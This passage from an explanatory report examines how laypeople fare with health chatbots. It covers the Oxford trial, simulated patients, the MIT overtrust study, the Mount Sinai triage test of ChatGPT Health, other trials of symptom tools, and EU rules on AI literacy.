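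The people who used GPT-4o did not seem to notice that it had failed to help. They did worse than the control group at naming the condition, but were more likely to say they would recommend an LLM to friends or family for medical purposes.

### Where the right condition got lost

The models could clearly identify the conditions, so the loss must have occurred between the vignette and the participant's final answer. Bean and colleagues searched every conversation for relevant conditions, so the loss can be divided into two steps.

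| Share of cases with a relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, given the full vignette | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Mentioned in the conversation with a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Named in the user's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

On average, relevant conditions were named about 26 percentage points less often in conversations with users than when the chatbot was given the full vignette, and at least 34 points less often again in users' final answers. When a relevant condition came up in the conversation, users included one in their final answer at most about half the time.

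To explain the first loss, the researchers read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and vignette. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out information the model needed. One user with the gallstones vignette asked Command R+ about stomach pain without saying exactly where it was or how often it came, and the chatbot suggested indigestion. In seven of the 16 conversations, the user mentioned more symptoms later, unprompted or because the chatbot asked.

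The sample of 30 conversations is small, so the true share of incomplete first messages could be anywhere from about 36% to 70%. The New York Times report overstates this result by attributing about half of the mistakes to user error. In 16 of the 30 conversations, the first message was incomplete, whether or not a mistake followed.

Reading transcripts also takes some judgment. For *How sensitive do we want AI to be?* (2026), two people rated the chatbots' interaction skills in long conversations from the same trial. When a chatbot failed to reply, one rater thought it was a technical fault and the other called it hostile.

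Several users also limited what they could learn by asking mostly yes-or-no questions. Asking whether the symptoms could be due to stress, for example, encourages a chatbot to discuss little else. One participant more cleverly held back some of the symptoms, then used them to check the conditions the chatbot suggested.

The second loss had more to do with how users chose among the conditions the chatbot mentioned. The chatbots mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34.0% of these were on the doctors' list. Users then named 1.33 conditions on average, and 38.7% of those were on the list. Picking at random from the chatbot's conditions would have given about 34%. The difference is very small but probably real, because the two 95% intervals do not overlap.

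A GP who worked on the trial suggests another reason in Business Standard's *AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself*. Participants did not always notice the relevant condition in the conversation, or remember it when they wrote their answer. Both lead to under-reliance. But nobody recorded what participants thought before they opened the chat, so relative AI reliance (RAIR) can't be calculated from the trial. The trial also doesn't show whether participants considered the right suggestion and rejected it or never took it in.

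The scoring may explain part of the gap between the models and their users. An answer counted as right if it included one matching condition, and wrong conditions carried no penalty, so a longer list was more likely to count as right. Participants usually named only one or two conditions. A model asked for every relevant condition could easily name more.

### Two messages about a headache

The users were not to blame for everything that went wrong in the conversations. Two people with the headache vignette each told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o advised one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Emergency care was correct, because the vignette described a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a life-threatening bleed around the brain.

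A Reuters report published by Newsmax, *Study: AI Chatbots Regularly Give Wrong Health Advice* (2026), emphasises that the user who got the right advice had written "worst headache ever", while the other had called the headache "terrible". In their notes on the two transcripts, Bean and colleagues point out that only the user who got the right advice mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly. A sudden start is an important sign of this kind of bleed, so that message contained more useful information.

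The other user had still typed enough to warrant better advice. A severe headache with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light can also mean meningitis, an emergency that was on the doctors' list for this vignette. GPT-4o could have prompted the user to say how quickly the headache had started. In the New York Times report, Andrew Bean asks whether it is up to users to know which symptoms matter, or partly up to the model to draw them out. Doctors normally ask about symptoms and don't expect patients to arrive with a complete, well-ordered history.

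Other errors came entirely from the models. In two of the 30 conversations, the chatbot gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones when the user gave more details. In two others, it focused on a single term, such as "Saudi Arabia", that had little to do with the problem. One chatbot told a user in the UK to call an incomplete American phone number and, in the same conversation, the Australian emergency number.

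Some users without medical training corrected the chatbot's mistakes, though the trial does not show how often this happens. For example, one person given the kidney stone vignette corrected Llama 3's initial misreading of the symptoms and reached the right conclusion.

### Why exam questions did not predict the results

Developers often test a model's medical knowledge with multiple-choice questions from licensing exams. To see whether such a test would have predicted the trial's results, Bean and colleagues selected 236 questions from MedQA, a widely used collection, that mentioned conditions relevant to the ten vignettes. They compared each model's score on these questions with the scores of the people who had used it.

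The models mostly scored above 60% on the exam questions, roughly the pass mark for humans. The exam score was higher than the users' score for conditions in all 30 combinations of model and vignette, and for dispositions in 26 of the 30. In several combinations, the model answered more than 80% of the exam questions correctly while fewer than 20% of its users gave the right answer. The exam scores were largely uncorrelated with the users' scores, so they were little help in predicting which vignettes people would find hard.

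The missing correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because some vignettes had very few matching questions. There were only six on tinnitus, where a single question changes the score by 17 percentage points, and ten on subarachnoid haemorrhage. Noise this large would weaken any correlation. The gap between exam scores and participants' scores is more convincing, but the comparison is imperfect because exam questions offer answers to choose from, while participants had to name a condition without a list of options.

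A better exam would have had the same problem, because exams don't test the two steps where most of the loss on conditions occurred. In the trial, an untrained person selected the facts to give the model and then decided what to do with its reply. In an exam, someone with medical training has already selected the relevant facts, and the model's answer is final.

### Simulated patients

Simulated patients should come closer to real users, because they at least hold a conversation. Bean and colleagues repeated the trial with GPT-4o playing every participant. They told it to act as a patient without medical knowledge, use everyday language and not invent symptoms. It then discussed each vignette with one of the three chatbots and answered the same two questions. Ten runs for each combination of model and vignette produced 300 conversations.

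| | Right condition | Right disposition |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the full vignette | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

Accuracy on conditions also fell a good deal with simulated patients, so some of the drop may come from relaying the case in short, everyday messages. But it fell almost twice as much with people, and accuracy on dispositions fell only with people.

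Simulated patients also varied far too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of vignette and chatbot, the disposition was either right in all ten runs or wrong in all ten. Real people given the same vignette and chatbot differed much more from one another. A developer who tested with simulated patients could therefore conclude that a chatbot handles a vignette perfectly when a large share of real users would get it wrong.

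A simulation that overestimated how well people would do could still be useful if it identified the difficult cases. To test this, Bean and colleagues used the simulated patients' score on each vignette to predict the real participants' score. A slope of 1 would mean that when simulated patients did ten points better on one vignette than on another, people did too, while a slope of 0 would mean that the simulated scores didn't help predict the real ones.

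For dispositions, the slope for GPT-4o was 0.33, with a margin of error of 0.25. Real users' accuracy was about 33 points higher on a vignette that the simulated patients always got right than on one they always got wrong, so the simulation was a weak but somewhat helpful predictor. For Llama 3 and Command R+, the slopes were 0.31 and 0.20, with margins of error at least as large as the slopes. For conditions, all three slopes were close to zero or slightly negative (−0.01, −0.17 and −0.01). Each slope is based on only ten vignettes, so the margins are wide, but the simulation clearly did not work as a substitute for people.

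One likely reason is that an LLM can't easily suppress its medical knowledge. GPT-4o has learned that a stiff neck matters when someone has a headache, so it may mention the stiff neck first even when told to have no medical knowledge. *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (2026) cites earlier research in which LLMs playing users showed superhuman knowledge and varied less than real people do.

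Newer models have improved the simulations, but it is still unclear whether simulated patients behave like ordinary users. *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (2026) compares virtual patients based on several LLMs, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, with people trained to play patients with breathing problems. The LLMs reproduced the clinical content well but differed from the role-players in conversational style, language and emotional expression. Even a perfect match would leave the question open, because trained role-players are not the same as worried people at home.

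Averages can also hide the problem. *The Average Patient* (2026) compares simulated psychiatric patients' questionnaire answers with those of real respondents who had the same total score. The simulated patients' individual answers deviated from the real ones in ways that a developer who checked only the distribution of total scores would have missed.

Developers still use the method for tools aimed at patients, and *Patient-Facing AI System for Symptom Guidance Using Simulated Encounters and Physician Review* describes one such validation. These tests are a sensible first step because they can reveal a model's own errors cheaply and without risk to anyone. In the Oxford trial, though, such a test would have missed nearly half of the drop in accuracy at identifying conditions.

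### How far the results apply

The participants weren't ill. Ethan Goh, who led the trial of GPT-4 with 50 US doctors, told the New York Times that people may talk to a chatbot differently about their own health than about a made-up scenario. It is hard to say whether this raised or lowered the scores. Participants could copy from a tidy written account of the symptoms, while a real patient has to notice the symptoms first and may be frightened or in pain. But a real patient can answer questions that the scenario doesn't cover, and has much more reason to read the reply carefully than a participant paid £2.25 for the whole study.

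All four groups had the same kind of vignettes and the same pay, so these conditions probably distort the scores more than the differences between groups. They could still affect the comparison if carelessness lowers scores more when participants type an incomplete question to a chatbot than when they skim a web page. The vignettes also covered mostly common conditions, which people may recognise without help. A chatbot might help more with a rare disease, as GPT-4o did for the medical students in Germany.

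Comparing users with the models alone is less informative than comparing them with the control group, because people at home don't have a case description that three doctors have revised until the right choice is clear. The 94.9% shows that the models contained the relevant knowledge, but better users couldn't be expected to match that score. The comparison between GPT-4 alone and the doctors who used it has the same problem.

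All three models are also more than two years old. OpenAI told the New York Times that it has phased out the version in the trial and that current ChatGPT models answer health questions much better. According to the company's own data, they are also about six times as likely to ask a follow-up question. If that is right, the first loss should shrink, because the chatbot can ask about symptoms the user forgot to mention. The second loss is less certain to shrink. A newer model might name fewer wrong conditions, but users would still have to notice the right one and keep it.

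Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but say it is unclear whether people using them will also do better. The GP writing in Business Standard argues that studies of newer versions for triage (sorting patients by urgency) suggest the same problems remain. Later trials with real users are better evidence than a company's internal data or a general expectation.

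The result also doesn't apply to every kind of AI tool. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment led to more appropriate patient care-seeking decisions* (Xi, 2026) summarises a study by Cotte and colleagues in which a platform designed to assess symptoms reduced patients' uncertainty and led to more appropriate use of care.

### Laypeople's trust in wrong answers

Although the Oxford participants often left out chatbots' correct suggestions, a study from the MIT Media Lab suggests that people trust AI medical advice too much. In *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, published in NEJM AI, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) asked 300 people to judge short answers to medical questions.

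For the 2024 preprint *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, researchers took 150 questions and doctors' replies from HealthTap, a website where patients put questions to registered doctors. They had GPT-3, a model much older than any of those in the Oxford trial, answer the same questions. Four doctors judged 56% of GPT-3's answers accurate and the rest inaccurate. The researchers then selected 30 accurate AI answers, 30 inaccurate ones and 30 of the doctors' HealthTap replies.

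In the first experiment, participants tried to tell whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. They were right about half the time, no better than guessing, and were about as confident when wrong as when right.

In the second experiment, 96 people rated ten answers each without knowing who had written them.

| | Doctors' replies | Accurate AI answers | Inaccurate AI answers |
|---|---|---|---|
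| Judged valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthy (1 to 5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Complete and satisfactory (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| Would follow the advice (1 to 5) | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |

Participants rated the accurate AI answers significantly higher than the doctors' replies for validity, trustworthiness and completeness. Their average ratings for the inaccurate AI answers were also slightly higher than for the doctors' replies, but those differences could be due to chance. *MIT study finds patients trust AI medical advice more than doctors* (Digital Health Insights, 2025) therefore overstates the result when its headline adds "even when it's wrong". The result is still worrying, because participants accepted 87% of the inaccurate answers as valid.

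The doctors' replies set a low standard for comparison. PsyPost's *Startling study finds people overtrust AI generated medical advice* notes that doctors tend to contribute to such forums voluntarily and may not have given their best answers. Some of the replies were hasty and full of typing errors, and participants found them harder to understand than the AI's. In one example, a patient asks whether lung reduction surgery will fix air trapped under the skin. The doctor says no and explains in clipped medical language that the usual cause is a collapsed lung, which needs a drainage tube. GPT-3 replies in one smooth sentence that the surgery might help, with no guarantee. A reader without medical training could easily prefer GPT-3's answer.

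The label "inaccurate" may also have been too harsh for some answers. An answer received it if one doctor rated its accuracy "yes" and the other three "maybe", even though none had called it wrong. The four doctors knew that an AI had written the answers, which seems to have affected their ratings. When six other doctors rated AI answers and doctors' replies without knowing the source, they found no significant difference in accuracy. Three of the original doctors, who did know, rated the AI's answers clearly lower. If some of the "inaccurate" answers were acceptable, the 87% overstates how gullible the lay participants were.

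Participants' mistake in the MIT study was mostly a failure to notice errors in well-written text. Automation bias doesn't explain it, because the study doesn't show that people trust an answer because it comes from an AI. In the second experiment, participants didn't know the source. In the third, the researchers labelled answers as coming from a doctor, an AI or a doctor assisted by AI, regardless of who had written them. The labels made little difference overall. Where they did matter, participants trusted accurate AI answers more when they thought a doctor had written them. Similarly, *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review, cites experiments in which people said they would be less likely to follow a chatbot's advice than a doctor's.

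### Missing right advice and trusting wrong advice

The two studies are compatible because they gave people different tasks. In the MIT study, participants saw one answer at a time and decided whether it was acceptable. In the Oxford trial, participants talked with a chatbot that made several suggestions, most of them wrong, and had to choose among them.

Suppose a chatbot names three conditions, one of which is right, and explains all three equally well. A user who trusts the chatbot completely but can't tell which condition is right, and names only one, will miss the right one two times out of three. When she does, her answer will look like under-reliance, although she doubted nothing the chatbot wrote. If the chatbot suggests only one condition and it is wrong, she will accept it, and her answer will look like over-reliance.

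In both studies, people had little ability to tell right medical statements from wrong ones. The MIT participants accepted 95% of accurate answers and 87% of inaccurate ones. The 95% they rightly accepted is analogous to a RAIR of 0.95, and the 13% they rightly did not accept to a relative self-reliance (RSR) of 0.13. These add up to 1.08, where 1 means no ability to discriminate. The measures are only analogous because participants did not first give an answer of their own. The Oxford participants' choices were right 38.7% of the time, compared with about 34% for random picking.

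This explanation is inferred from two experiments with different models and different people. Some of the Oxford participants may instead have ignored a correct suggestion because they distrusted chatbots or had already made up their minds. Two others explained their choice by the chatbot's manner, one saying it "seemed pretty confident". To separate these causes, a trial would have to record what people think before they open the chat and ask afterwards which suggestions they noticed.

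If the explanation is right, general advice to trust chatbots more, or to trust them less, won't help people choose better among a chatbot's suggestions. A chatbot could make the choice easier by stating which condition is most likely, which is most dangerous and which symptom would distinguish them. Users would then have a reason to prefer one suggestion over another, if the chatbot had the facts it needed and ranked the conditions correctly.

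## Testing health chatbots for the public: ChatGPT Health and structured interviews

Researchers can test whether a chatbot judges urgency correctly by giving it the facts of a case, but they need human participants to test whether it can get those facts from someone who doesn't know which ones matter. A January 2026 test of OpenAI's ChatGPT Health involved no users. Trials in Germany, China, Pakistan and the US have studied laypeople using symptom apps, ordinary chatbots and chatbots that lead the conversation.

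### What ChatGPT Health offers

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health on 7 January 2026 as a separate space within ChatGPT. More than 230 million people a week were already asking ChatGPT about health and wellness. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026), users can connect their medical records and apps such as Apple Health so that replies draw on their own data. OpenAI first offered it to a small group from a waitlist, excluding users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. On 23 July it announced the launch to adults in the US.

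It is fair to test ChatGPT Health's advice on urgency, even though OpenAI describes the product as a support for medical care, "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". OpenAI reports that more than 260 doctors helped shape the replies, including how urgently they encourage people to see a clinician. The company also evaluates the underlying model with its own test, HealthBench, which scores replies against criteria written by doctors, including whether a reply directs people to the right level of care.

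Connected records could fill in some of what users forget to type, such as the result of last month's kidney test, but users still have to describe new symptoms, such as a pain that began this morning.

### Sixty vignettes in sixteen versions

Two days after the launch, a team at Mount Sinai in New York began a three-day stress test. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) used 30 scenarios ranging from a sore throat to a severe asthma attack. Each scenario had two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added measurements such as vital signs and laboratory results. Three doctors agreed on the right triage level for each. They accepted only one level for half the scenarios and either of two neighbouring levels for the other half, which were edge cases.

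The researchers then wrote 16 versions of each vignette, varying the patient's race (Black or white) and gender (man or woman), whether the message included a statement playing down the symptoms, and whether it mentioned an obstacle to getting care. They ran each version of the 60 vignettes in a new conversation, producing 960 responses. According to the study log, the underlying model was GPT-5-mini with extended reasoning.

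For the 480 responses to vignettes with a single right answer, the results were:

| Right level of care | Responses | Correct | Too low | Too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 128 | 35.2% | – | 64.8% |
| See a doctor in the next few weeks | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| Go to an emergency department now | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | – |

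ChatGPT Health did best in the middle of the range and worst at both ends. Most of the errors on patients who could stay at home came from vignettes without measurements, for which only 4.7% of responses were right, compared with 65.6% when measurements were included. Sending such patients to a doctor wastes appointments, but the mistake is cautious and, without measurements, understandable.

### Two patients behind the 52%

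The finding that advice was not urgent enough in 51.6% of emergency responses needs the most careful interpretation, because the 64 responses concern only two patients. One is a 36-year-old whose asthma attack has lasted 12 hours, and the other is a 23-year-old with type 1 diabetes who is developing ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. The advice was not urgent enough in 28 of 32 responses about the asthma attack and 5 of 32 about ketoacidosis, so most of the errors came from one scenario.

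According to the peer review file, one of the journal's reviewers raised this problem. The reviewer also objected that the 16 versions had little effect on the advice, and that Ramaswamy and colleagues had therefore not really stress-tested the model 960 times.

During the review, the researchers added four textbook emergencies: a stroke, a severe allergic reaction, bacterial meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health sent the patient to the emergency department in all 128 responses to these. Across all six emergencies, it recommended less urgent care than the patient needed in 33 of 192 responses, or 17%. Neither 17% nor 52% is an estimate of how often it would fail in real emergencies, because the researchers picked the scenarios and nobody knows how common each kind of emergency is among its users.

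The asthma result is still worrying. The patient had used a rescue inhaler four times with only partial relief. In the version with measurements, low oxygen and raised carbon dioxide in the blood, together with the weak breathing test, pointed to impending respiratory failure. In the explanations that Ramaswamy and colleagues reproduce, ChatGPT Health instead relied on the patient's ability to speak in full sentences and advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. A user could hardly have described this case better, so more skill at describing symptoms would not have helped. She would have needed to know enough about asthma to reject the advice.

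Extra data didn't always help either. For ketoacidosis, all 16 responses were right without the laboratory results, but five of 16 were wrong when the results were included. One of the wrong responses named early ketoacidosis as the most likely explanation but still advised waiting, because the patient was alert and could keep fluids down. As in the Oxford trial, a model could identify the condition and still recommend the wrong level of care.

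### When someone plays the symptoms down

A statement that played down the symptoms had no significant effect in cases with one right answer. Among patients who needed care within 48 hours, the advice was not urgent enough in 13.4% of responses with the statement and 17.9% without it.

In edge cases, however, recommendations shifted in 13.3% of responses with the statement and 3.3% without it. Epocrates' summary, *ChatGPT under triages high risk emergencies in structured evaluation*, reports that the shift was towards less urgent care. Both the paper and the summary give an odds ratio of about 11.7, which looks larger than the fourfold difference in percentages because it compares responses within the same scenario.

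The harm also looks smaller than the ratio suggests, because the doctors accepted two levels of care for every edge case. Only three of the 480 edge-case responses fell below the lower of the two. Playing symptoms down therefore mostly moved the advice from one acceptable level to another. The shift could still matter, since many real patients are borderline and some have a relative who plays down their symptoms.

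Race, gender and obstacles to care made no significant difference, but the test could easily have missed one. For race, the 95% interval includes anything from Black patients having half the odds of getting advice that was not urgent enough to their having more than seven times the odds.

### An unpredictable crisis message

An OpenAI spokesperson said in *ChatGPT Health 'under-triaged' half of medical emergencies in a new study* that ChatGPT Health is supposed to refer users who express suicidal intent to 988, the US crisis line. The researchers tested this with seven scenarios involving suicidal thoughts and collected 32 responses to each. The crisis message appeared in 41 of the 224 responses.

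Whether it appeared could depend on details that should have been irrelevant. For one high-risk patient, it appeared all 16 times when the vignette contained only symptoms, and never when the vignette also included laboratory results and vital signs. For another patient, it appeared 16 of 16 times with these measurements and 7 of 16 times without them. Two other high-risk patients never received it.

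Ramaswamy called the pattern "inverted to clinical risk", but the data show inconsistency more clearly than inversion. The message appeared in 17% of responses for the three highest-risk scenarios, 24% for the three middle-risk scenarios and 6% for the one lowest-risk scenario. The pattern depends heavily on one scenario, whose title describes passive suicidal thoughts although the table lists them as active. Moving it to the lowest-risk group would raise that group's share to 39%, which would fit his description better.

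The crisis message was also separate from the advice on urgency. In the clear-cut psychiatric cases, ChatGPT Health recommended too low a level of care in only one of 64 responses. A missing crisis message is still serious, because someone in danger may need to talk to a person within minutes.

### OpenAI's objection

An OpenAI spokesperson told the GP magazine Pulse that the company welcomed independent research but that the study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health. The spokesperson said the company continuously updates the model.

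The prompts partly support this objection. ChatGPT Health had to use only the information in the message and answer with one of four letters, even if it would normally ask clarifying questions. No option covered seeing a doctor the same day, so a reply that urged prompt treatment still had to become either "within 24–48 hours" or "go to the ER now". The versions with measurements also presented the results as newly posted to a patient portal, though few people at home with a worsening asthma attack have a blood gas result.

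The chatbot's error rate with real users could be higher or lower than its rate with vignettes. When a reviewer raised a similar criticism, Ramaswamy and colleagues replied that the true rate is probably higher, because complete, well-organised vignettes are the best case. That doesn't follow, because although real users leave things out, a chatbot that can ask questions may recover some of what is missing, and in the ketoacidosis scenario the chatbot did better with less information.

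Because the test had no human users, it also can't show what people would do after getting the advice. A patient told to see a doctor within two days might phone a clinic at once or wait at home while her breathing gets worse. The test does show that the January version could fail on at least one dangerous case even when given all the relevant facts.

Continuous updates make such results go out of date, but they don't guarantee improvement. For *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice* (February 2026), Kopka, He and Feufel tested 22 OpenAI models between January 2025 and January 2026. They used 45 cases in which real people had asked an online community whether to seek care. Each model was given each case ten times. The best model, o1-mini from 2024, chose the right level of care out of three in 74% of attempts, and newer models were not better overall.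 GPT-5.2 with reasoning, one of the newest, made 217 errors in 450 attempts, an accuracy of about 52%.

All but one of those 217 errors were too cautious, unlike the asthma error, which understated the urgency. Only two of the 45 cases were emergencies, so this test provided little evidence about the kind of case where the Mount Sinai test found its most serious failures. The mix of cases also affects which remedies appear to work. Taking the least urgent of ten answers raised the models' accuracy by four points on average, because most of their errors overstated the urgency. Doing the same for the asthma patient would make a dangerous answer even more likely.

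### An app and a chatbot in Germany

A purpose-built app might require less skill from its users than an ordinary chatbot. *Technology-supported self-triage decision making* (Kopka, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial from March 2024 that compared the symptom-assessment app Ada with ChatGPT. Each of 600 laypeople read one of 27 vignettes based on real patients' written descriptions of their symptoms. They chose between emergency care, a doctor's appointment and self-care, saw the advice from one of the two systems, and chose again.

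| Right level of care | Before Ada | After Ada | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency care | 63.6% | 81.8% | 68.2% | 90.9% |
| Doctor's appointment | 82.8% | 83.4% | 83.8% | 85.7% |
| Self-care | 13.1% | 36.9% | 16.3% | 8.1% |
| All cases | 53.2% | 64.5% | 54.8% | 54.2% |

Ada raised overall accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, while ChatGPT left it unchanged. Almost all of Ada's advantage came from cases that needed no doctor. Laypeople were already too cautious about these cases, and ChatGPT made them more cautious. The gains in emergencies look large for both systems but could be due to chance, since the percentages suggest only about 22 answers per group.

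In the trial, the research team entered the symptoms into Ada and pasted the whole vignette into ChatGPT. Participants saw only the results, so the difference between the systems came from the advice and how participants responded to it. Because no participant answered Ada's questions, the trial doesn't show that those questions made up for users' lack of skill.

The trial recorded answers before and after the advice, so it should be possible to calculate relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR). But the published counts contradict each other. The paper counts 170 people in the Ada group who were wrong at first and then saw correct advice, but if 53.2% of the group's 301 participants were right at first, only about 141 can have been wrong.

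In a separate part of the study, 24 people used the systems themselves and talked through their decisions. Some found ChatGPT's advice too generic to act on. One was sure the symptoms weren't urgent, but became confused when ChatGPT listed the worst possibilities first. When people couldn't reconcile the advice with what they already believed, they tended to choose more urgent care. This may explain why so few chose self-care after reading ChatGPT's reply.

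Kopka and colleagues also picked Ada because it had been among the best apps in earlier tests. *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* (Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel, 2025), a review of 19 studies, found that apps chose the right level of care in 11.5% to 90.0% of cases, compared with 57.8% to 76.0% for LLMs and 47.3% to 62.4% for unaided laypeople. Someone who downloads an app at random could therefore get advice much worse than her own judgment.

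### Trials in China and Lahore

A much larger trial could show whether people do better with a chatbot than with an ordinary web search. Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China* is the registry record of an experiment with 6,360 adults. Each read one of 48 vignettes, named up to three possible causes and chose a level of care. They then used either DeepSeek (V3 or R1) or a search engine, and answered again. The researchers also gave the vignettes to four models alone and to 33 experienced doctors.

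The trial ran from 27 April to 1 July 2025, according to Huazhong University of Science and Technology. The record lists it as completed but contains no results, and none seem to have appeared elsewhere. The trial should usually detect a difference of around 3.5 percentage points between the two groups if they are about equal in size. Unlike the Oxford trial, it recorded what people thought before they opened the chat, so researchers could calculate RAIR and RSR.

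One of the study's rules could distort the comparison. The researchers excluded people who finished in under six minutes with DeepSeek or under three minutes with a search engine. If the stricter limit removed more careless participants from the DeepSeek group, the chatbot will look better than it is.

Lahore University of Management Sciences, which tested nudges for doctors, is now trying to redesign the chatbot for laypeople. Its paper *Improving AI-Assisted Medical Diagnosis and Triage by the General Public* describes a version of GPT-4o with two fixed instructions. It must ask targeted questions before it suggests anything, and its final reply must follow a template that lists possible conditions, the approximate likelihood of each, and a recommended level of care with brief reasons.

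The two instructions address the two points at which the Oxford participants failed to identify the right condition. The questions should bring out symptoms that users forget to mention, and the template should help them choose among the suggestions. The control group uses ordinary GPT-4o, and both groups may also search the web with AI summaries switched off. GPT-4o is an old model, but both groups use it, so the trial can still measure the effect of the redesign.

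The trial has no results yet. It began on 25 July 2026, was still recruiting two days later and should finish in July 2027. If each of the 220 participants gave one answer, the trial could reliably detect only a difference of about 19 points or more, though using several scenarios per person would let it detect smaller differences. It also tests the questions and the template together, so a good result won't show which of them helped.

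### How SymptomAI asks its questions

Evidence on the questions alone comes from a Google study of people with real symptoms. Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026), in *SymptomAI*, offered a research chatbot through the Fitbit app in the US between June 2025 and April 2026. It ran on Gemini, with Gemini 2.0 Flash behind the ordinary chat. The researchers randomly assigned 13,917 people who completed a conversation to one of five versions:

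| Version | How it gathers symptoms | When it lists possible diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | The user decides what to mention | No set point |
| Fixed questions | Standard questions in no more than six turns | After the interview |
| Flexible questions | The same topics in its own words, skipping irrelevant ones | After the interview |
| Free interview, running list | Whatever questions it chooses | At every turn |
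| Free interview, final list | Whatever questions it chooses | At the end |

The fixed questions are the ones medical students learn to ask when taking a history: where the symptom is, when it began, how severe it is, what it feels like, how often it comes, what makes it better or worse, and which risk factors the patient has. Asking when the headache began could have helped the Oxford participant who didn't mention that it started suddenly.

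The researchers counted a list as accurate if its top five diagnoses included the one that the participant later reported from a clinician. Each of the four interviewing versions was more accurate than the ordinary chat. The two based on standard questions were accurate in 77.5% of cases and the two free interviews in 72.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. Apparently, a chatbot doesn't need scripted questions as long as it is required to question the user before answering.

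Breda and colleagues report an average improvement of 27.57% over ordinary chat. Ordinary chat was therefore accurate in about 47% of cases if they mean percentage points, or about 59% if they mean a relative increase. Either gap is large, and the random assignment makes the interview a likely cause. The main doubt is about dropout, because only about a third of the 40,000 people enrolled completed a conversation. If impatient people were more likely to abandon the longer interviews, those who remained may have given better descriptions anyway.

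Clinicians who read 517 of the transcripts and made their own lists were less accurate than SymptomAI. But they could not ask their own questions, so this comparison is weak evidence of how a consultation with a doctor would have gone.

The diagnoses are another weak point. Only 1,228 participants reported one, either at the start or after a reminder two weeks later. Those who reported one at the start may have used words they had learned from their doctor. People who read the list, decided that nothing was wrong and stayed at home are mostly missing, although they include those whom falsely reassuring advice would hurt most.

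The study therefore gives good evidence that a chatbot can make up for users who don't know what to mention. The accuracy figure covers only SymptomAI's five diagnoses. Nobody scored what participants concluded from them or whether they sought the right level of care, so the study doesn't show whether users would choose well from the list.

### What each kind of test can show

| Kind of test | Example | What it can show | What it can't show |
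|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | Ramaswamy and colleagues | Wrong advice on a fixed message, and whether small changes in wording alter it | What users would leave out, or do with the advice |
| Simulated user | GPT-4o as patient in the Oxford trial | Errors that arise over a conversation | How much real people vary, and what they overlook |
| Vignette with human users | Bean and colleagues; the German trial | Whether people decide better with the tool than without it | How people describe and act on their own symptoms |
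| Real patients followed over time | SymptomAI, in part | Accuracy on real symptoms and, with full follow-up, what people did and how they fared | The cause of any benefit, unless there is a comparison group |

A failed test of the model alone is more informative than a pass. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice when it has every relevant fact, even skilled users are unlikely to get safe advice from it, and a company can find this out in days. A chatbot that passes may still do badly when people use it, as the Oxford trial showed. Bean and colleagues therefore recommend systematic testing with human users before a health chatbot is released to the public. John Mafi, a doctor at UCLA who was not involved in the ChatGPT Health study, also called for controlled trials before such products are released.

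Trials with vignettes are a practical next step, provided that participants type in the symptoms themselves and record a decision before and after the chat. Researchers can include as many emergencies as they like. But, as in the Oxford trial, the participants aren't ill and the case is already written out for them.

Following real patients removes these limits but makes emergencies hard to study, because they are rare. Kopka and colleagues chose their 45 cases to match the mix among people who look for such advice online, and about 4% were emergencies. If 10% of people with an emergency waited too long without a chatbot and 15% did with one, a trial would need about 680 emergencies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference. That would take roughly 15,000 users per group. A large company could recruit that many, since Google enrolled 40,000 people through the Fitbit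 app, but it would also have to find out what happened to everyone, including those who never saw a doctor.

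## Rules that assume a competent user

Many current rules count on the user, or the user's employer, to be competent, rather than making companies show that people use a medical AI system safely before it goes on sale. The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, relies on their competence in Article 4 (AI literacy), Article 14 (human oversight) and Article 26 (the people who carry out that oversight). In the US, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) leaves some software unregulated on the grounds that a doctor can check its advice.

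### AI literacy under Article 4

Article 4 applies to providers, which develop an AI system or sell it under their own name, and to deployers, which use one in their work. A hospital that reads X-rays with AI is a deployer. The original wording, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 4 AI literacy*, required both to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent", a "sufficient level" of AI literacy among their staff and anyone else operating AI on their behalf. This duty applied from 2 February 2025.

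The EU weakened its AI literacy duty with the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), providers and deployers must now take measures "to support the development" of AI literacy, but they don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. According to the preamble, a strict duty did not suit every kind of organisation and burdened smaller companies in particular.

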